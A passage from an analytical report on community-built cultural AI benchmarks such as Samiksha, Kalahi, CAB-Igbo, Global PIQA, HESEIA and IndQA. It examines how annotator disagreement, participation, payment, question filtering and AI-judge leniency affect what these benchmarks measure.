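Some of the extra agreement comes from the study's design, since the 60 artificial respondents were ten models, several from the same family, with six prompts each. The agreement still matters for evaluators who want models to replace human annotators. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests treating several models and people as a panel of raters and keeping their disagreement in the later analysis. If the models agree too readily, most of the panel's disagreement will come from the people, and adding more models will make the question look more settled than it is.

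Separate answer keys suit cases like Imo and Ebonyi, and they can show whose answers a model gives by default. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked models about India without naming a region, the models chose answers from the north and centre 30 to 40 percent more often than expected. It is hard to decide which groups should get a key. Recruiting by country is easiest, but in Davani and colleagues' data the group that agreed most shared moral values, not a region. Separate keys also need more annotators, and a model has to identify which key applies. Naming the country in the prompt barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on Lee and colleagues' posts.

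Recording the distribution of answers keeps the minority's answer, but the scoring rule can still favor the majority's. Suppose 60% of residents answer A and 40% answer B, and a model's score for each answer is the share of residents who agree with it. A model that always answers A averages 0.6, while a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, as the residents do, averages only 0.52. If the evaluator instead compared the model's whole distribution with the residents', the second model would score perfectly.

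Estimating a distribution of answers also requires many annotators. The standard error of a 60 percent share is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and about five with a hundred. Distributions are unsuitable for questions of fact, because a model shouldn't earn credit for reproducing the share of people who wrongly think the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

Dropping contested items is the simplest way to handle disagreement and probably a common one. The CAB-Igbo team removed questions on which its reviewers could not agree. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, has two native speakers per country check each item and discards any item that either finds invalid. This works well for badly worded questions, but when the disagreement is about the culture, dropping the item removes part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

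A national test limited to questions with the same answer in all five regions would keep only 52 of the 515 questions in Madhusudan and colleagues' Indian dataset. It would keep more than a fifth of those about traffic, but only two of the 109 about festivals and rituals. Every remaining answer would be uncontroversial, but the test would barely measure knowledge of Indian festivals. This is construct underrepresentation, even though Indians supplied every answer.

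Dropping disputed items also raises the measured agreement between annotators. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know if a norm is universal or specific to one culture, reports that all three annotators agreed on 97.4 percent of its norms, after excluding norms that failed to get at least two of the three votes. When people labelled norms from scratch, chance-corrected agreement between two of them was 0.78. *ScopeBench* also marks the 85 norms with split votes and publishes the vote shares, so users can exclude those norms or score them separately.

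*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) also measures how much ratings of each stereotype vary and separates out the fifth with the most disagreement. About 40 percent of the stereotypes had no variation, but a stereotype needed only two ratings to be included in the analysis, and two people can easily agree by chance.

Whoever sets the rule for combining annotators' answers therefore influences the answer key as much as the annotators do. Jha and colleagues publish every annotator's label and let each user choose how many votes a stereotype needs. Using the same labels, a company that requires all three residents to recognise a stereotype will test its model on 1,171 stereotypes, while a company that requires only one will test on 7,750.

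## Benchmarks built with communities: case reports

Someone decides what to ask people before a team decides how to combine their answers. Six recent projects involved community members at that earlier stage, mostly as question writers, and their makers have published accounts of how it went.

Samiksha tests how well AI models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes its creation in the summer of 2025 by Microsoft Research India, the Indian data-work organisation Karya, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance. Kalahi, from 2024, tests models on what a Filipino would do in everyday situations. In one, a grandmother at a family reunion holds out her hand to a nine-year-old, who should press it to their forehead rather than shake it. Montalan,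 Ngui and colleagues (2024) explain in *KALAHI* how they wrote the benchmark with people from the Philippines.

Teachers and pupils, mostly around the Argentine city of Córdoba, wrote the 45,416 Spanish sentences about social groups in HESEIA, which is meant to show whether models recognise stereotypes (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI created IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, with help from 261 Indian experts (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). The other two benchmarks in this section are CAB-Igbo and Global PIQA.

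The table shows who held each of the five authoring roles.

| Project | Defined the concept | Wrote the items | Set the answer key | Checked the items | Scored the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | Researchers, after interviews with five civil-society groups | 15 paid local workers | Nobody, as it has no key | Karya's staff | 23 paid local workers |
| Kalahi | Researchers and four native speakers | The same four speakers | The same four speakers | 17 other Filipinos | Software |
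| CAB-Igbo | The research team | A native speaker and a linguist | The same two people | Other native speakers | Software, and one linguist for open answers |
| Global PIQA | The organisers | 146 groups, mostly of researchers | The same groups | The groups and the organisers | Software |
| HESEIA | A university team, using older categories of bias | Teachers and pupils | The writers, by offering a sentence | Teachers, their friends and relatives | Software |
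| IndQA | OpenAI | Indian experts | The same experts | Other experts, and OpenAI's own models | An AI model |

Community members wrote the items in all six projects, but the organisers always had a part in defining the concept being measured. These reports are therefore mainly evidence about insiders as writers and checkers of items. The organisers were often insiders to some degree too. For example, Kalahi's lead author grew up in the Philippines, and HESEIA's team works in Córdoba.

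### What the participants added and what got lost

Kalahi's organisers started with the most common Google searches in the Philippines from 2018 to 2023, which were largely for news, translations and song lyrics. They found these too narrow and held brainstorming sessions with four native speakers, who then wrote 84 questions. Seventeen other Filipinos reviewed the questions in discussion groups and said the best answer often depended on a person's income, religion or closeness to the others involved. The team added such details, which expanded the set to 150 questions.

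For Samiksha, researchers interviewed one representative from each of five health organisations and drew eight topics from the interviews, with one or two example questions for each. In one example, a woman can't speak freely to her gynaecologist, who tells her mother everything, and she wants to change doctors without awkwardness. Karya's workers then wrote 810 questions of their own. Several concern conflicts within families, such as when grandmothers say a newborn should be breastfed at once but the hospital says otherwise.

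The examples also steered the writers. After seeing one about snakebite, several people wrote about rat bites. An example about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. So even questions that local people wrote from scratch partly reflect what the organisers showed them. Karya's coordinators also sent back questions that sounded like a textbook.

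The scoring criteria changed more from community to benchmark. The health organisations wanted a chatbot to first ask for missing details, reassure people without prescribing, and consider their families. One organisation accepted slightly optimistic answers that sent the user to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Hamna and colleagues reduced all this to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

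Those four criteria would suit a chatbot in any country. They leave out family circumstances, and the test can't reward a model for asking a question back, because each model gets only one turn. The organisations had described a good answer in some detail, but the score reflects little of what was distinctive in their description. Hamna and colleagues reply that they meant the criteria as a broad lens for non-experts and want a separate rubric for experts. This is reasonable, but until that rubric exists, a high score on Samiksha is weak evidence that a model meets the organisations' wishes.

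### Young, educated and connected

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses "elite capture" to describe the better-off members of a group steering its resources or agenda towards their own concerns. The worry for benchmarks is that the insiders who are easiest to recruit will define their community for everyone else in it.

Samiksha's 15 question writers were 19 to 36 years old, and 14 had studied at university. All used AI chatbots regularly, which Hamna and colleagues present as an advantage because such people know how users talk to chatbots. This experience probably helps in judging whether an answer is clear. But one of the topics is elder care, and writers this young will usually ask about it as relatives rather than as patients.

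The writers' circumstances may also explain why, as Hamna and colleagues noticed, questions written from scratch tended to be less urgent than those people send to chatbots already in use. Healthy graduates filling in a spreadsheet may find it hard to imagine needing advice right away about a sick child. The team also had workers translate 260 real questions from a chatbot's records into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made no sense outside the original conversation.

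Most of the other projects recruited from similarly narrow groups. *Global PIQA*'s more than 350 contributors were largely language-technology researchers who speak the languages they wrote in. IndQA's experts include a chess grandmaster, several professors and an actor with over 750 film credits. SPICE, the survey of Indian stereotypes, relied on students. Kalahi's reviewers varied in income and age but, as Montalan and colleagues acknowledge, they described the culture of people who grew up in or around Manila.

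For a question about the temples of Odisha, a professor who studies them is a better source than a random resident, just as Romney and colleagues' consensus method gives more weight to informants who know more. Eminence is more of a drawback in IndQA's "Everyday Life" category, where a film star's knowledge of bus fares may be out of date.

HESEIA reached furthest beyond this group. Its writers included pupils aged 13 to 19, about a third of the teachers lived in rural areas, and 85 percent taught at schools where some pupils were poor. But teachers needed free Saturdays and their school's permission to attend, and Ivetta and colleagues suspect that teachers already interested in technology were overrepresented. The team offered a paper version of the classroom exercise for schools with poor internet access but collected data only from classes that used the online tool, so pupils at those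 schools could do the exercise without their sentences entering the dataset.

In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers outside the English-speaking world often have to conform to English-centred benchmarks to get noticed. Global PIQA shows how this could work. Its contributors could choose any topic, but the format came from an English test, in which a short prompt has one right and one wrong completion. The organisers also defined a question as culturally specific partly by whether its words translate badly into English. For the official set of 100 questions per language, they dropped questions that looked trivially easy in English translation and gave priority to culturally specific ones. An ordinary question about drying laundry would be less likely to be included than one about a festival dish, even if its writer thought laundry was more typical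 of local life.

*Global PIQA* describes its questions as snapshots from particular authors that don't necessarily represent whole cultures. Some contributors also drew on people around them. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents, and another spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends.

### Who gets paid and who can object

Mona Sloane and colleagues have criticised "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair but gives them little influence over it. They argue that organisers should recognise participation as work. Abeba Birhane and colleagues have likewise warned that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends.

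The five health organisations that contributed to Samiksha received no payment. Each gave a few sessions of about an hour, and the researchers decided how to turn the organisations' input into topics and criteria. Hamna and colleagues plan to have the organisations review the questions and rubrics in later rounds, but in the first round they apparently had no formal chance to reject what the researchers made of their input.

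The team defends this as all the organisations could manage. It had first planned for them to write questions with model answers, but found that they were willing to help and too short of time. It now intends to pay them. An hour of consultation can be worthwhile if it changes the list of topics, so the small amount of time doesn't by itself make the participation a pretence, and the organisations' lack of a veto is a better reason for doubt.

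The other projects offered different things in return. *Global PIQA* gave every contributor of an included dataset co-authorship, on the theory that researchers with their names on a paper write better questions than poorly motivated crowdworkers. HESEIA's teachers weren't paid for their sentences, but they received a free, officially accredited 36-hour course, of which writing took up at most two hours. They also helped draft the consent form and designed their own lessons. The course changed their views of AI. By the end, more than 60 percent disagreed with each of five statements about AI, including that it can make any kind of decision.

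Cost limits how many communities a project can cover. HESEIA's course cost 300 dollars per teacher, or about 111,000 dollars for the 370 who enrolled. Samiksha's workers got 10 rupees per question, so all 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees (roughly £70) in piece rates, on top of training and coordination. Scoring costs more, because workers receive 20 rupees per evaluation task. Having one person rate one model's answers to every question would cost 16,200 rupees, twice the piece rates for writing the questions, and that cost recurs with each new model.

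Hamna and colleagues had people and two AI models rate the same answers from Qwen3, Sarvam-M (an Indian model) and Llama 3.1. Both the people and the AI judges ranked Llama last. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M. Across individual answers, the AI judges' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's ratings and 0.40 with each other's. The AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks.

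The low correlation may not be entirely due to the AI judges. If two people rating the same answer would also often disagree, no judge could correlate strongly with either of them. The main analysis doesn't compare people's ratings with each other, but the workers found accuracy hard to assess. Hamna and colleagues suggest using AI judges for rough ranking and people for the most important decisions.

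### Insider questions that nearly every model could answer

Igbo speakers wrote and reviewed the questions in CAB-Igbo, which meets most of what critics of outside authorship ask for, but the benchmark still has serious validity problems.

Three of the eight models, AfriqueQwen 14B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B, scored 99 percent or more on the English multiple-choice questions. The weakest, GPT-OSS 20B, got 97 percent right when it answered, but it often used up its word limit on reasoning and returned nothing, which counted as a wrong answer. When every model gets about 97 percent or more of its answers right, a buyer can't use the test to tell which one knows Igbo culture best.

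Uzor and colleagues tested the same models on 59 questions with and without answer options, pooling English and Igbo prompts, and the models did far worse without the options. Gemini chose the right option 97 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini fell from 87 percent to 2 percent. Even when everything was in English, only 4 percent of the eight models' open answers were correct, so language wasn't the main cause.

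Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions reward pattern-matching, and their own example suggests how. A proverb says that families share resources with the extended family first, and one wrong option says that people must divide resources into strictly equal portions, "disregarding family hierarchies, to promote absolute egalitarianism". Anyone can guess that this isn't an Igbo proverb, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant easiness. Testing models on the options alone would show how often the wording gives away the answer.

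The open format is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its only human rater was a native-speaking linguist, who scored 1,415 answers from 0 to 2 on each of the four criteria. Gemini then rated the answers of the other seven models. In the table, agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Criterion | Linguist's average | Gemini's average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the culture | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
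| Completeness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Quality of language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Suits the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The judge was good at recognising fluent language, partly because the task was easy: several models produced gibberish in Igbo, sometimes just repeating one word. On cultural accuracy, it gave about ten times as many points as the linguist. Uzor and colleagues treat the linguist's scores as the gold standard and conclude that the judge is too lenient. They are probably right, but a very strict linguist would produce the same gap, and no second person scored the answers.

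The rubric also may not have worked as intended, because the linguist gave every answer the same score for truth as for completeness. Uzor and colleagues explain that an answer can't be rich if it is wrong. But a correct, brief answer should score higher for truth than for completeness, so either no model gave such an answer or the linguist was in effect making one judgement and recording it twice. The team says it used one scorer because it lacked money, and it plans to have two people score 100 to 200 items.

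Insider authorship didn't prevent uneven coverage either. Food and festivals account for 140 of the 296 questions (47 percent) and funerals for 25, an emphasis one might expect from an outsider. The team also tested whether models could tell Imo's customs from Ebonyi's by asking them to answer as people from each state. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. However, question writers had been told to avoid regional differences that would make several answers valid, so each question has the same correct answer in both states. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may be unsuitable for detecting regional knowledge.

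### Keeping only what the company's models get wrong

To avoid easy questions, OpenAI had experts write difficult ones in ten subject areas, each with an ideal answer and a weighted list of criteria. It then tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models failed. OpenAI says this leaves room to measure progress, and the English half of CAB-Igbo shows why a company would want that.

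The filter also changes what the benchmark covers. Suppose the experts write 600 questions about literature and monuments, which are well documented, and 400 about everyday life. If the models fail 20 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, the filter keeps 120 questions about literature and monuments and 280 about everyday life. The share about everyday life rises from 40 to 70 percent. The filtered set may be more useful for finding weaknesses, but it no longer reflects the experts' view of what matters.

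This filtering also affects comparisons between companies. If OpenAI's model and a rival's each answered 60 percent of 1,000 draft questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, keeping only the 400 questions that OpenAI's model failed would give it a score of zero and the rival about 60 percent, although the two are equally good. The real distortion is smaller, because OpenAI kept questions that most of several models failed, and models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI warns that the method could put its models at a disadvantage, and plans to use IndQA to track the progress of one model family over time.

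Selecting questions that existing models fail can also exaggerate later progress. A model may answer a borderline question correctly half the time. If it happens to fail when OpenAI filters the questions, the question stays in, and the model has an even chance of getting it right next time without having improved. A later model of the same ability would have the same chance, so it could appear better than the one that failed. Since GPT-5 took part in only some of the filtering, part of its lead over GPT-4o on IndQA may come from the selection of questions.

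Finally, the filter keeps faulty questions at a higher rate than sound ones. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 drafts have a wrong answer key. Good models will fail nearly all of them, because the key marks correct answers as wrong. If 30 percent of the sound questions also survive, the final set has 291 sound questions and about 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share has risen from 3 to about 9 percent. Other experts reviewed IndQA's questions until they were satisfied, which should have removed many faulty ones, but OpenAI doesn't say how many they found.

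The website Parameter reports that GPT-5 scored below 40 percent on IndQA. OpenAI had already discarded the questions its models answered well, so the score doesn't show what share of an Indian expert's questions GPT-5 could answer. Publishing scores on a random sample of the draft questions, before filtering, would give readers that information and take little work.

An AI model also scores answers to IndQA's questions, using the experts' specific criteria for each question. This is easier than judging cultural accuracy in general, as Gemini had to do for CAB-Igbo. But in Johnson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o applied some precise criteria well and others badly, and OpenAI does not report how often its grader agrees with the experts.

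### Checks by people who weren't involved

Kalahi is the only one of the six benchmarks whose published account includes scores for people who had no part in making it. Three Filipinos answered all 150 questions and chose the intended answer 89.1 percent of the time. At least two of the three chose it on 142 of the questions. The best of nine models, SeaLLMs 3 7B Chat, scored 46.0 percent, compared with 24 percent for guessing. All nine were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

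The people and the models also took the test differently. The three Filipinos picked each answer from a list. Montalan and colleagues didn't show the models a list, because models can be sensitive to the order of options. They calculated how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as the model's choice. A model might pick the right custom from a list but assign a higher probability to another answer when scored this way, so some of the 43-point gap may come from the difference in method.

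A high human score shows that the answer key matches what Filipinos would choose, but not that matching it is good for users. In one question, a parent who isn't rich has an eight-year-old with severe flu. Llama 3.1 advised taking the child to hospital. Montalan and colleagues describe this as culturally irrelevant, because poorer families often can't afford treatment and wouldn't think of going to hospital first. They are right about the cost, but a doctor might prefer Llama's advice. They define a relevant answer as one that helps and doesn't harm, but interpret scores as similarity to the average Filipino. These two standards can conflict when people do something only because they are poor. The insiders accurately reported what people do, and the conflict comes from the definition.

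The closest thing to an outside check on Samiksha came later. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project a month before the summit, says the benchmark had grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas. It also says that subject experts and civil-society partners reviewed a sample of the community's ratings and agreed with them, but it doesn't give the sample size or the rate of agreement. Some of the reviewers had helped to shape the project, so they weren't entirely independent.

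*Global PIQA* reports that native speakers checked 97.8 percent of its questions more than once, but the checkers were largely the contributors themselves, and the main text gives no human scores. This makes the lowest results hard to interpret. On the natively written questions in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, the best model scored 59 percent, where guessing would score about 50. With 100 questions, the standard error is about five points, so the model may have been guessing. It may know very little about Burushaski life, or some of the questions may be ambiguous. Having a few Burushaski speakers answer the questions could settle which. The translated half of the benchmark allows fairer comparisons between languages but deliberately leaves out local customs.

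Ivetta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether people outside the schools recognise HESEIA's stereotypes. They conclude from tests on four models that the dataset contains stereotypes the models haven't learned. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to recognise 53 percent of HESEIA's sentences as stereotypes, against 33 percent of those in a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, and the other three models also missed a larger share of HESEIA's.

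Another explanation is that some of the sentences aren't stereotypes. The writers wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a teacher from Buenos Aires is rich or poor. At most one sentence in that pair is likely to express a common belief. The comparison appears to include all 45,416 HESEIA sentences. For the English CrowS-Pairs it gives 1,508, which is the number of pairs in that test and suggests that only one sentence from each was included. A model that doesn't recognise the rich teacher as a stereotype is behaving sensibly, but its response would make HESEIA look harder. Asking some adults in Córdoba which sentences they had heard before would distinguish between the two explanations.

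### What another team would have done

The six reports show that some teams can complete projects like these. In HESEIA, 66 percent of teachers stayed to the end, compared with a regional average of 41 percent for such courses. Teams rarely publish papers about projects that fail partway, so the success rate across all attempts is probably lower than the published cases suggest.

The case reports also document errors that local people found. In Global PIQA's translated half, one question depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both, so the organisers dropped it from every language. Two others used compass directions, which Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for. In a final review of the natively written questions, contributors changed 7.3 percent of them.

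Benchmarks built with communities also reveal subjects that existing lists omit. HESEIA's writers could label each sentence with a standard category of bias, such as gender or nationality, or mark it "other". They chose "other" for 36 percent of the labels in sociology classes and 27 percent in mathematics. One sentence in the collection says that *cuarteto*, Córdoba's dance music, is for uneducated people. It combines class with a local taste that an imported list would be unlikely to mention.

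None of the projects had an outside team attempt the same job, so the reports can't show that outsiders would have done worse. The closest evidence is Global PIQA's record of contributors who used AI models to draft questions. Sixteen of the 146 groups did so, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept had kept 15 and 22 percent. A Tamil group called the models' suggestions "consistently inadequate". To interpret these figures, we would need to know how many human-written drafts the same people would have rejected, preferably when they didn't know which drafts came from a model.

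An outside team could probably have found some of the errors too. A company that hired an Ekpeye speaker for an afternoon to check its translations would have learned about the compass directions, because the speaker would have noticed the problem in the translated question. It is less clear whether anyone would have told the company about the gynaecologist who reports to her patient's mother, and nobody has measured how often an outside team would think of such a question.
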